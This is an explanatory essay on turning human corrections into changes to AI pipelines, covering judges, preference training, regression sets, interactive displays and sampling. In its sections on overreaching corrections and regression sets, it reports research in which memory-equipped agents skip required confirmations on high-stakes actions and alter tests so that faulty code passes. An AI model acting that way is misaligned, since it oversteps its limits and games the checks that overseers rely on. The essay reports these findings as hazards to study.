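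In Databricks' own tests with up to 50 examples, updating a judge with MemAlign cost about $0.03 and took about 40 seconds. Methods that rewrite the judge's prompt, including GEPA, cost $1 to $5 and took 9 to 85 minutes. On examples the judge had already seen, MemAlign often agreed with the experts more than 90% of the time, while the other methods often levelled off in the 70s or 80s. Its lead mostly disappeared on new examples, where it judged correctness better than the other methods but did about equally well on the other criteria. Searching the memory also adds 0.8 to 1 second per item, or two to three hours for 10,000 items graded one after another.

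In the same tests, the judge learned slightly more from written explanations than from grades alone when it had five examples or fewer, and the gap narrowed as examples were added. An expert with ten minutes to spare will probably help more by explaining a few decisions than by grading a long list.

A harder trial came from Databricks' engineers, who needed judges for the data-analysis notebooks that their coding agent, Genie Code, produces. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, had experts grade 50 notebooks on up to nine dimensions, with scores from 1 to 3 and a short reason for each. The AI judges used the same written rubrics as the experts but were too lenient. After MemAlign, the average error fell on three of the dimensions, measured on notebooks that had played no part in the teaching:

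| Dimension | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Using the trained model | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Handling missing data | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The other six dimensions showed no significant improvement. The judge's error rose slightly, though within the range of chance, on exploring the data, the dimension on which the experts had disagreed most. Nosov and colleagues then removed the saved examples and kept only the guidelines. The gain on missing data disappeared, and the error on record-keeping, which the judge had graded well before anyone tried to improve it, rose from 0.06 to 0.40. A general rule taken from a few comments can evidently make grading less accurate when the judge doesn't also have the examples behind it.

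Experts can also write the standard. In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), an AI judge scores medical answers against rubrics written by physicians. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the benchmark, which covers 5,000 health conversations. The best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower than the average. They also remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

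A rubric applies a physician's judgement to answers that no physician will read, and it shows which criterion an answer failed. For the complaints, one criterion could require the row to list every fall, and another could forbid listing the illness the medicine treats. However, the Genie Code experience showed that a judge and an expert can interpret the same rubric differently, so somebody still has to compare their grades.

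### Training on preferences

To train a model on the falls comment, a developer first has to turn it into data. The usual form is a comparison. Row A lists the dry mouth and the falls, row B lists only the dry mouth, and the analyst prefers A. A reward model, which is a model trained on human preferences to score outputs, gives each row a number, rA and rB. The Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, converts the scores into a probability:

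probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69.

Training then compares this prediction with the analyst's choice. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to her choice. If she prefers A, the loss is −ln(0.69), or 0.37. If she prefers B, it is −ln(0.31), or 1.17. Training also adjusts the scores more strongly when she disagrees with the model. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the scores is one minus the probability of her choice, so it is 0.31 if she prefers A and 0.69 if she prefers B.

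One comparison carries little information, so developers often ask people to rank several answers at once. Ranking 9 answers gives 36 comparisons, one for each pair. OpenAI used such rankings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* explains that OpenAI kept all the comparisons from one prompt together during training because they were so closely related that the model would otherwise overfit. The 36 comparisons therefore provide much less information than 36 separate judgements. If the analyst misreads one answer and ranks it last, all eight comparisons involving that answer can be wrong.

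In the next stage, the language model writes answers and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely while keeping the language model fairly close to its original state. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It replaces each score in the formula above with a measure of how much more likely the model is to write that answer than it was before training.

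A comparison records which row the analyst preferred but not her reason. Row A is also longer than row B, and a reward model that sees many such pairs may learn to favour length, so the language model can then earn higher rewards by writing longer answers. A rubric preserves more of the reason. Developers can have an AI judge grade each answer against a rubric and use the total as the reward, so the rubric's author influences everything the trained model writes. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes training a model on answers paired with the comments they received, without a numerical reward, so that it can produce the sort of answer that would earn a favourable comment.

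Training can also start from a single comment, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write requests to which a comment applied, and others that looked related but to which it did not. They added unrelated requests from an existing collection, then trained the model to prefer revised answers where the comment applied and to keep giving its original answers everywhere else.

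The experiment tested 100 comments using Mistral 7B, a small model that is now well out of date. One score measures how well the model follows a comment where it applies (1 is best), and the other measures how much the comment changes other answers (0 is best).

| Method | Follows the comment where it applies | Changes answers where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Comment placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
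| Direct preference optimisation alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Stephan and colleagues' method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Most of the benefit came from showing the model examples where the comment did not apply. Each comment needed 1,920 of these extra examples, which came from GPT-4 and the existing collection without extra work for the person who wrote the comment.

### What each route costs

The falls comment could take any of these routes, and they make different demands on the analyst.

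| Route | Labels needed | Speed | Reach beyond the corrected case | Likely side effects | Tracing and undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the instruction or a step | One comment by hand; a scored set of examples for GEPA | Minutes by hand; up to an hour or more for automatic rewriting | Every later case | New wording disturbs unrelated cases | Restore the previous version |
| Storing a note or example | One comment | Almost at once | Cases for which the software retrieves it | Notes that are too broad, out of date or never retrieved | Delete the record |
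| Adjusting the judge | Some gain from 2 to 10 examples; about 50 in the Genie Code trial | Under a minute with MemAlign | Every output the judge grades | Good outputs fail, or bad ones pass | Delete the record or go back to the old judge |
| Training a model | Many comparisons, or one comment and many generated examples | A training run, followed by tests | Every use of the model | Changes in unrelated tasks | Usually retrain from an earlier version |

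The entries in the last column hold only if somebody kept records. A sentence that the analyst typed into the instruction is easy to trace if the version history shows her name, the date and the complaint that prompted it. Tracing is harder when software combines five colleagues' notes into one new prompt, or several comments into one guideline. Removing one person's contribution then means rewriting the prompt or guideline without it. After ordinary training, there is no sentence to remove. However, Stephan and colleagues trained a separate small add-on to the model's weights for each comment, and when they combined add-ons in pairs, both comments still worked. A developer who kept the add-ons separate might be able to drop one later, though Stephan and colleagues did not test that.

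Training is hard to justify for one comment from one analyst. She can add the falls to the instruction today, check the results for a few weeks, and save training for corrections that have worked on many complaints.

### When a correction reaches too far

Suppose the software turns her comment into the note "List every health event in the complaint." The next table includes the falls, but it also lists high blood pressure as a suspected side effect of the blood pressure tablets, because patients mention the condition the tablets treat. The correction has overgeneralised, meaning the system applies it where the person who made it would not.

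*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this can happen. The system may write a note that is broader than the original comment, as in the high blood pressure example. Or the note may be accurate, but the system applies it too widely when it acts. If the stored note read "List falls even if the patient doesn't blame the medicine" and the pipeline still began listing high blood pressure, rewording the note would not be enough.

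One set of experiments used AI agents with a memory. During a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old file, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote a note about this for later sessions. An AI judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on a five-level scale. The researchers then gave agents these notes in simulated tasks with much more at stake, such as changing the account for a large payment. Without a memory, two Claude models acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With the notes, one did so in 66% to 81% of cases and the other in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task.

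Giving the agents a transcript of the original conversation instead of a note usually reduced the problem, but the two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases. Keeping the analyst's exact words is therefore a sensible precaution, but it isn't enough on its own. How broad a note looked didn't reliably predict how often an agent misused it, so reading the notes can't replace testing what the system does with them. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this failure and loaded every note automatically, so the rates in everyday use may be much lower.

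Grading gets worse in the same way. In the experiments, some users said they had been hurt by feedback that missed their errors, and the agents made notes to be more critical. One model then flagged flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. An analyst who tells a lenient judge to be stricter should check how it grades some good rows as well as bad ones.

### Catching the damage with a regression set

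A regression set is a collection of old cases, with their expected results, that someone reruns after each change. Software developers have long used such sets to check whether a fix has broken something else. For the complaints pipeline, the set might be 100 complaints that the analyst has already checked.

A higher average score can hide new errors. If the old instruction gets 80 of the 100 complaints right and the new one gets 85, the new one may have fixed 12 complaints and broken 7 that used to be right. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a release process built around these two counts. Each round produces one candidate version and states which kind of failure it should fix. The process reruns the old cases and lists every pass that became a failure and every failure that became a pass. It promotes the candidate only if the repairs are mainly of the intended kind and the new failures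 are few. There is no universal threshold for promotion, and an analyst might reasonably reject a version that fixes 12 minor omissions but misses a death that the old version caught.

New failures of this sort are common. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on long chains of coding requests and used AI judges to classify what went wrong. Between 37% and 55% of first failures, depending on the model, came from breaking something that already worked. When an existing test failed, it usually covered a feature the same agent had built for an earlier request. In the complaints pipeline, the equivalent would be a July correction about dosages that undoes the June correction about falls.

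A rerun is also needed when the model changes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no sign that predicted in every setting which correct answers would become wrong after an update.

One rerun may not show whether a change helped, because a language model can give different answers to the same complaint. *VERSE* (2026), which describes an automatic method for improving the software around an AI agent, reports that about half of the changes between pass and failure did not recur when the agent tried again. An early proposal, tested only on the kind of task it was meant to fix, repaired three tasks and broke two others. The optimiser's instructions then required every trial to include at least one task that already worked.

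The set can only reveal errors in the kinds of cases it includes. Stephan and colleagues' near misses are a good model, because a correction is most likely to be wrongly applied to cases that resemble the one that prompted it. To test the falls rule, the analyst could include a patient who fell out with the pharmacist, one whose mother fell last winter, and one who mentions high blood pressure only as the reason for the tablets. A set containing only complaints about falls would show that the correction works but would not reveal any of these errors.

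The expected results can be wrong. If the analyst approved the dry-mouth row before she thought of falls, that row may be in the regression set as a correct answer, and the improved pipeline will fail the test for listing the falls. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) measured this problem by recording the faulty outputs of 60 agent skills, which are reusable procedures, as if someone had verified them. The resulting tests blocked 31% of correct repairs. Letting the system retire such tests reduced this to 8%, while the share of harmful changes it missed rose by only one percentage point. Tests that required an exact match with an old output also scored 26 points lower when the researchers paraphrased the inputs. For the complaints, checking that the row lists a fall is a better test than comparing it word for word with an approved row.

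However, the AI should not be able to retire or rewrite tests unsupervised. Liang and colleagues had agents update outdated tests for correct code and write notes about it. The agents then worked with correct tests and faulty code, such as a permission check that let unknown users delete things. In 82% of cases, one model with its own notes from ten earlier sessions changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without a memory. Most of the altered tests expected the faulty result. The regulator's analyst should therefore keep her regression set where the pipeline's AI can't edit it, and approve each change to an expected row herself.

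## How can a display turn an analyst's actions into feedback?

The regulator's analyst could correct the pipeline in words because she knew what was wrong with the dry-mouth row. Often, though, an analyst sees that two complaints belong together, or that one row should rank above another, before she can explain why. Semantic interaction is a way to use that knowledge: the software infers changes to a model's parameters from what the analyst does to a display, such as dragging two documents together.

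Dowling, Wenskovitch and colleagues, in *A Bidirectional Pipeline for Semantic Interaction*, apply the term "semantic interaction" only to tools that meet three conditions. The analyst can manipulate the display directly, the tool interprets her intent and updates a learned model, and the purpose is to help her make sense of the material. A slider that sets a parameter doesn't qualify, because the software stores the value she chose without needing to interpret her intent.

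### What a drag can mean

Many analysis tools draw a collection of documents as a map, with a dot for each document and similar documents close together. In *Visual to Parametric Interaction (V2PI)*, Leman, House and colleagues (2013) start from the fact that people could already rearrange or highlight the dots, which left the model behind the map unchanged, or adjust the model with sliders. Endert and colleagues objected to this kind of slider because it makes sense only to someone who knows the algorithm.

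Visual to parametric interaction combines the two. The analyst changes the picture, and the software converts her change into new parameter values and redraws everything. Leman and colleagues give examples of how software might interpret different actions:

| Display | What the analyst does | A possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in clusters | Moves two documents from different clusters into one | Give more weight to the features they share |
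| Map of documents | Changes the documents' relative positions | Give less weight to the features that shaped the current map |
| Network | Deletes a link between two items | Lower the correlation between them |
| Classification tree | Deletes a branch | Lower the probability of that class |

Developers have to choose these interpretations in advance, and some actions have no sensible interpretation. In one of the paper's examples, a user tidies up by dragging a cluster labelled "rain, snow, storm" to a corner because it seems unimportant, but the movement could look just like a correction. If the regulator's analyst moved complaints aside after reading them, a tool that treated every drag as feedback would start looking for something those complaints have in common.

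### A worked example with three complaints

Suppose a map arranges complaints by two features. The first number is 1 if the patient mentions a fall, and the second is 1 if the patient mentions waiting on the phone. Complaint A is (1,0), a fall and no phone wait. Complaint B is (1,1), with both, and complaint C is (0,0), with neither. Each feature has a weight, and the two weights add up to 1:

squared distance = fall weight × (difference in falls)² + phone weight × (difference in phone waits)²

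With both weights at 0.5, A is 0.5 from B because they differ only in the phone wait, and 0.5 from C because they differ only in the fall. On the map, A is therefore as far from B, which also involves a fall, as it is from C, which does not. Computing the layout from the weights is called the forward problem.

The analyst now drags A and B together until the squared distance between them is 0.2. The software has to solve the inverse problem of finding the weights that would produce her layout. The phone weight must be 0.2, so the fall weight must be 0.8. The software then redraws the whole map with the new weights. The table adds a fourth complaint, D, coded (0,1) for a phone wait without a fall.

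| Pair | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The distances on the screen are the square roots of these numbers, so the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.71 to 0.45, while the gap between A and C grows from 0.71 to 0.89.

The analyst asked only for A and B to be closer, and she may not have been looking at C, which moved away from A. The change suits her if she is looking for falls. But C and D have also moved together, because phone waits now count for less, and a colleague who uses the same map to study the phone queues would find it harder to read. Leman and colleagues intend a drag to have these wider effects. Their method learns parameters that affect the entire display, rather than pinning the moved documents in place and fitting the others around them.

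The example has a single solution only because it has two weights with a fixed total. If A and B also differed in a third feature, such as the patient's age group, the drag would show only that the phone and age weights should add up to 0.2. The software would need another rule to divide that total between them, such as staying close to the old weights. The drag also doesn't show whether the analyst was moving A towards B or away from C.

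Dowling and colleagues describe how the tool Andromeda does this with real data. Its forward step, weighted multidimensional scaling, calculates each dot's position in two dimensions from many features and their weights. When the analyst rearranges some dots, the inverse step estimates new weights from their positions, and the forward step then repositions every dot. Other tools apply the idea to different displays. In Podium, people reorder the rows of a table, and the software learns which attributes explain their ranking. In Intent Radar, they drag a keyword towards the centre to make it more relevant.

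Podium's approach would suit the ranked table that goes to the safety committee. If the analyst moved a few reports of fainting above the many reports of dry mouth, the software might learn to give severity more weight than frequency. But new weights can only change how much existing features count. If the pipeline never extracted the falls, she would have no row to move and the software would have no feature to reweight.

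### When the software puts its guess into words

A language model can interpret an analyst's actions without a separate formula for each. *Semantic Prompting* (Tang, Tahmid and colleagues, 2026) describes S-PRISM, a system for people who collect documents and write a report about them. The user groups documents in frames, highlights passages and attaches notes, and a language model writes a first report from this layout. The user then keeps rearranging the material and clicks a button to update the report.

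Earlier systems of this kind rewrote the whole report after each change. A small move could alter the wording throughout, so the user had to recheck sections she had not meant to change. This is the same problem as the unrequested change to C, but a reworded sentence is easier to miss than a dot that has moved across a map.

S-PRISM detects 15 types of user action, including moving a document into another frame and deleting a highlight. One AI agent then infers why the user took these actions and how the report should change. Another agent revises the report under instructions to avoid needless rewording, edit only the sections the user had in mind, and preserve the structure. The screen shows the inferred intent in orange and the revised text in green, and the user can undo the revision.

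Showing the inferred intent matters because the same action can call for different edits. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a user highlights a keyword because she wants it in the conclusion, but the model inserts it into an ordinary paragraph. If the display shows the inferred intent, she can see that the model inferred the wrong one, not just that the edit was poor. A map could similarly show "falls now count for 0.8 and phone waits for 0.2" after a drag.

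In Tang and colleagues' tests, S-PRISM made more precise revisions than systems that regenerate the report. The 14 participants in their user study valued its support and used it to refine their reports step by step. But the comparison was with full regeneration, and an analyst today could also type "add the falls to the second paragraph and leave the rest alone". Typing is probably better when she can say briefly what she wants. Dragging and highlighting are more useful when pointing is easier than describing, as with the flower petal in Shen and colleagues' example, or when she has noticed a resemblance that she can't yet name.

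### Five stages between the AI and the feedback

A drag is only the last part of what an interface does. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* offers a reference model that divides the exchange into five stages. Applied to the complaints pipeline, they might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | In the complaints pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Data sampling | The software selects outputs for a person to judge | It picks 50 of the 10,000 rows |
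| Visual transformation | The software puts them into a form that is easier to judge | It groups similar rows |
| Interactive display | The person can move between the overview and the original material | Clicking a row opens the complaint |
| Analysis and interaction | The person explores and compares before deciding | The analyst opens several dry-mouth complaints and notices the falls |
| Feedback | The software records the decision in a form that can change the AI | She marks the rows as incomplete and writes a correction |

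A poor choice at one stage limits all the later ones. If the software groups the rows by the side effect the model extracted, the patient who fell in the kitchen is hidden in a large group labelled "dry mouth". Grouping complaints by their original text might put the ones that mention falls in their own group.

The paper uses the model to compare six interfaces. In an early one for training simulated robots, people watched two clips and pressed a key for left, right, a tie or "can't tell". Neither that interface nor an early one for comparing two chatbot answers had a visual transformation or an interactive display. Newer designs do more in the middle stages, such as splitting long answers into separate claims. Sampling has changed less. The paper recommends choosing the outputs that would yield the most information, but all six interfaces mainly used random samples or answers from one or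 more versions of a model. With only six entries, the comparison can help find gaps in a design but doesn't measure how much each stage contributes.

### Comparing groups instead of pairs

One of the six interfaces has been tested more thoroughly than the others. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wanted to speed up the collection of preferences for training a reward model. Judging one pair at a time is slow, and teaching a simulated robot to walk forward can take more than 700 comparisons. The person judging also can't choose which pairs to compare.

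Their interface shows all the robot's recent attempts in a circular chart. Software clusters similar movements. Each small segment on the inside of the chart is one attempt, and the larger segments around it are groups. The user clicks two groups, watches their clips side by side, removes any that don't belong, and chooses the better group. Coloured lines mark comparisons already made. Grey lines mark suggested ones, where the predictions of three reward models differ most about which group is better and least about the attempts within each group.

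The software then turns her choice into pairs. Groups of six and four clips could produce 24 pairs, but the software uses only six, the size of the larger group, so that every clip appears at least once. When Kompatscher and colleagues used all possible pairs, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

The researchers used the interface themselves to teach robots movements for which nobody had written a scoring formula. A two-legged robot learned to do the splits from 616 preferences, which took 40 minutes to give. A one-legged robot learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences given in 34 minutes. In 2017, a team had taught the same kind of robot a single backflip with 900 pairwise comparisons in under an hour.

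They also ran a simulation with three kinds of artificial user on six tasks, five times each. The software chose pairs for the "pairwise" user to judge and groups for the "groupwise" user to judge, while the "interactive" user chose the groups itself. The scores below share a scale on which the middle half of all results spans one point.

| Artificial user | Average number of preferences | Score relative to pairwise | Score when all gave equally many preferences |
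|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 400 | – | 0.58 |
| Groupwise | 1,209 | +0.41 (could be chance) | 0.00 |
| Interactive | 690 | +0.69 (statistically significant) | 0.92 |

The paper presents the +0.69 as a 69.34% improvement. But it gives the gap between the interactive and groupwise users as 28.04%, which is 69.34 minus 41.3. These figures therefore appear to be differences on the common scale, not percentage increases in reward.

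In the last column, where the numbers of preferences are equal, groups chosen by the software did significantly worse than ordinary pairs, so comparing groups is not an advantage in itself. The interactive user did better than the pairwise one, but the difference could be due to chance. This simulated user also selected groups by their true average scores, which a real person would not know. The simulation therefore shows how useful well-chosen comparisons can be, but it did not test whether people would choose them well.

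In a study comparing an interactive interface with a pairwise one, ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each, in varying order. They gave 86.7% more preferences on average with the interactive interface, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise one. The interactive interface therefore yielded about 167 correct preferences for every 87 from the pairwise one. The real gain is smaller, because the interactive interface counts one judgement as several related pairs, as InstructGPT's rankings did.

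Robots trained through the interactive interface scored 1,043 on average, against 648 for those trained through the pairwise one, and did better in seven of the ten cases. Because there were so few participants, Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim the difference is statistically significant. Participants found the interactive interface more efficient but harder to use, and one who got excellent results with it called it more mentally demanding. The interactive interface works best with fewer than 200 attempts on the screen, and its designers doubt it would scale to the huge range of text a language model can write.

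The researchers also told participants to prefer robots that moved to the right and to use height to decide close cases. This let the researchers count errors, but it meant that participants didn't have to work out their own criteria. Complaints would also take longer to judge, since a person can see at a glance that eight robots have fallen over but has to read each complaint.

### How many tools let people change the model?

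Bernard (2025), in *The Human-Data-Model Interaction Canvas for Visual Analytics*, observes that visual analytics frameworks have paid more attention to giving people insight than to getting knowledge from them. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, reviewed 184 systems from ten years of IEEE VIS, the main visualisation conference, and recorded whether anyone had used what they learned from the display to change the model, its data or its inputs.

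| What the paper on the system reports | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| People made changes within the tool | 60.3% |
| People made changes elsewhere, for instance in code | 12.5% |
| Changes that people could make, but did not | 12.0% |
| No changes | 15.2% |

In just over a quarter of the systems, people learned something about a model, but the model did not change as a result. The 28 systems in the bottom row mainly explain models. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be enough for an auditor, but an analyst responsible for next week's table needs a way to act on it.

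The survey also traces the routes by which people's knowledge entered the systems. A system can follow more than one route.

| Route | Systems | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a model's development | 118 | Most often training settings, then features, the choice of samples and the data |
| Labelling | 36 | Labels on examples |
| Language tasks | 40 | Often the prompt or another input to a finished model |
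| Acting outside the tool | 23 | Settings, code and data |
| Explanation only | 28 | Nothing |

Systems for steering development make up 64% of the total. The paper gives 80%, which doesn't match its own counts. Of these 118 systems, 95 displayed results from testing a model, while only 33 displayed anything about preparing the data. Xing and colleagues object that this emphasis on test results helps people find symptoms more than causes.

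Only about eight of the 184 systems used active learning, in which the software asks a person to label the examples it expects to learn most from. In most labelling tools, people had to find useful examples themselves. They often had little to guide them, because 22 of the 36 labelling systems showed neither the correct labels nor the model's predictions. Xing and colleagues recommend always showing the prediction, but they note that it may sway the person's judgement, which they list as an open problem. Kompatscher and colleagues left their reward models' scores off the screen for that reason.

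About 15 systems let people save earlier versions or return to them. Without saved versions, an analyst who wants to undo a drag from last month can't easily find out which weights it changed.

Almost no systems accepted typed prompts before 2022. Prompts have spread quickly since language models became common, usually alongside buttons and charts. In roughly 65% or more of the systems from 2022 to 2025, people made changes within the tool.

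### Do these displays make the results better?

The survey counts changes, but a change can make a model worse. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) had already examined this weakness through a close reading of 52 papers on such tools. Most of the papers promised improvements to a model or to the process of building it. In 27, someone made a change after using the tool, but in 12 of those, only the tool's own designers did. Only 19 of the 52 papers described or measured a change's effects.

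The tests were also narrow. Every paper relied on case studies, usually one to three examples in which the tool seemed useful. Several teams evaluated a tool with the same experts who had helped to design it, and in three papers the researchers themselves served as the experts during design. Many teams used familiar practice datasets, such as handwritten digits or labelled photographs. Researchers who already know what a dataset contains can easily build a display that reveals it, and Subramonyam and Hullman warn that such a tool may not work on other data. A successful case study shows that a tool can help once, but researchers would need many more cases, and a comparison with what experts do without the tool, to show that it helps on average.

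Subramonyam and Hullman accept small studies while researchers are still exploring designs, and object mainly to the broad conclusions drawn from them. Leman and colleagues are more careful about their conclusions, presenting their method as a way to explore data and saying that it guarantees no particular discovery. The criticism is also partly out of date, because the 52 papers appeared no later than 2022 and the 2026 survey suggests that newer tools more often let people act on what they see. But Xing and colleagues go too far when they call their findings unequivocal evidence of the benefits, because they did not measure whether the changes improved anything.

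Kompatscher and colleagues come closer to meeting the objection because they compared their interface with the standard one, counted errors and measured the trained robots' performance. But their study with people used one simulated robot and ten specialists, and the most important difference, in the robots' performance, could have been due to chance.

The regulator could run a more direct test before paying for a map of its complaints. It could give one group of analysts the map and another the plain table with a box for typed corrections, with the same complaints and the same amount of time. It could then run each corrected pipeline on new complaints and count the falls it still misses and the false side effects it adds. The time limit should include learning the map, because the other group could spend that time reading complaints.

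## Which outputs should the analyst look at?

The regulator's analyst has time to compare perhaps 200 of the 10,000 complaints with the rows the pipeline made from them. Which 200 she should read depends on her goal. A sample chosen to measure the pipeline's error rate is usually poor for improving it, and may also miss a dangerous error that she needs to catch before the committee sees the table.

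### Four ways to choose

In a random sample, every complaint has the same chance of selection, so the share of bad rows in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole table. Random sampling can also turn up kinds of error nobody has thought of, such as the missing falls. But it finds few examples of anything rare. If one complaint in 1,000 mentions a death, a random sample of 200 will contain no such complaints about four times out of five.

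Software can instead pick the cases where a model's confidence is lowest, such as rows that an AI judge rates as 52% likely to be right. Lewis and Gale introduced this method as uncertainty sampling in 1994, and it is the classic form of active learning. Labels on borderline cases help a model learn the boundary between categories, while labels on obvious cases mostly confirm what it already does. Uncertainty sampling tends to miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. It would probably have passed over the dry-mouth row, which followed the instruction exactly and so gave no reason for a low confidence score.

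The analyst can also read the rows on which two AI judges disagree. Seung and colleagues proposed a version of this in 1992, with a committee of models. At least one judge must be wrong about each of these rows, so they help the analyst find criteria that the judges interpret differently and faults in the judges. But if each judge wrongly passes 1,000 rows, and 700 of these are the same rows, the disagreements will include only 600 of the 1,300 bad rows. The analyst will miss the 700 that both judges passed. Shared errors are likely if both judges have the same instruction or run on the same model.

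To sample by expected harm, the analyst multiplies the chance that a row is wrong by the harm the error would do, then reads the rows with the highest results. A 2% chance of missing a death may deserve her time more than a 40% chance that the table lists a dry mouth twice. This method suits a last check before release, but a complaint will rank low if the pipeline has missed how serious it is. EvalGen's sampler, which Shankar and colleagues designed for grading, uses only the estimated chance that an output is bad.

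Targeted samples distort the average, but the analyst can correct for this if she knows each complaint's chance of selection. Suppose 2,000 complaints concern blood pressure medicines and 8,000 concern other medicines, and she reads 100 at random from each group. She finds 30 bad rows in the blood pressure group and 5 in the other. The plain average is 17.5%, but weighting each group by its size gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. Weighting cannot correct for complaints that had no chance of selection.

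### Errors among the cases nobody flagged

Many systems ask for feedback only on the cases they flag, which can't show how many cases they miss. Suppose a later version of the pipeline flags 500 complaints as mentioning a fall. The analyst checks them all and confirms 450, so the flags are right 90% of the time. If 2% of the other 9,500 complaints also mention a fall, the pipeline has missed 190 and found only 70% of the total.

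Training on those verdicts could make the flags more precise by removing the 50 false ones. It would not teach the pipeline that "my legs gave way" means a fall, because she saw no such complaints. It could even make the pipeline miss more falls if the software treats every unflagged complaint as a correct example of "no fall".

The remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged complaints. A sample of 200 would contain about four missed falls on average. If she found exactly four, she would estimate 190 missed falls in total, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50 to 480. That estimate is imprecise, but she would know that the pipeline has a problem, and she could read the four complaints to see what kinds of falls it misses.

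### Combining 200 readings with an AI judge

An AI judge can grade all 10,000 rows, but its pass rate may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to use a small set of trusted labels to measure the error in a large set of predictions and then subtract it.

Suppose the judge passes 9,000 of the 10,000 rows, or 90%. The analyst grades a random 200 herself, and the two sets of verdicts compare as follows:

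| | Analyst passes | Analyst fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 156 | 24 | 180 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge passed 24 rows that the analyst failed and failed 4 that she passed. Its pass rate in the sample is therefore too high by 20 rows out of 200, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting this from 90% gives a corrected pass rate of 80%.

Her sample also gives 80%, because the judge happened to pass 90% of both the sample and the whole table. If it had passed 92% of the whole table but still 90% of the sample, that would suggest her sample was slightly harder than the rest, and the corrected rate would be 82%.

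The gain is in precision. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate like this and the truth:

standard error = √(variance of the judge's errors ÷ 200 + variance of the judge's verdicts ÷ 10,000)

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the judge's error is +1 on 24 rows, −1 on 4 rows and 0 on the rest. The variance of the errors is the share of disagreements minus the square of the average error, or 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13. The variance of the verdicts is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error is therefore √(0.13 ÷ 200 + 0.09 ÷ 10,000), or 2.6 points, compared with √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or 2.8 points, for her sample alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from 75.0% to 85.0% with the judge and from 74.5% to 85.5% without it.

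The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but it needs the 200 rows to be a random sample. If the analyst had graded only rows where two judges disagreed, she would have measured the judge's error on unusually hard cases and subtracted too much or too little from the rest. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation assume that the choice of cases doesn't depend on earlier answers, though newer extensions let people choose cases as they go. The judge must also be independent of the 200 labels. If she has used them to teach the judge, it will probably look more accurate on those rows than it is elsewhere. Any mistakes in her labels also carry over into the result.

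### Why a weak judge saves so little work

Without the judge, the analyst would need about 243 readings to reach the same precision, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts save about 43 readings. Having it grade a million rows would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from measuring its errors on only 200 rows.

This may seem a small benefit from a judge that agrees with her on 172 of the 200 rows (86%). But a judge that passed every row would agree with her on 80% of them and give her no information. She needs a judge whose verdicts vary with hers, and this one fails only 16 of the 40 rows she fails. The correlation between the two sets of verdicts is 0.5.

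Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for pass/fail grades on a random sample, this correlation limits how much the judge can help any unbiased method. The judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 ÷ (1 − correlation²), which is 1.33 here. To get close to that limit, the analyst must give the judge's verdicts less than full weight, both in the overall average and in the correction. The best weight in this example, about 0.65, brings the standard error down to 2.5 points, equivalent to about 265 readings.

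The share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation, as Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) also show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the labels, 0.7 saves about half, and 0.9 saves about 81%. A better judge that disagreed with the analyst on only 8 of the 200 rows, four each way, would cut the standard error to 1.5 points even at full weight. The analyst would need about 740 readings to match that without the judge.

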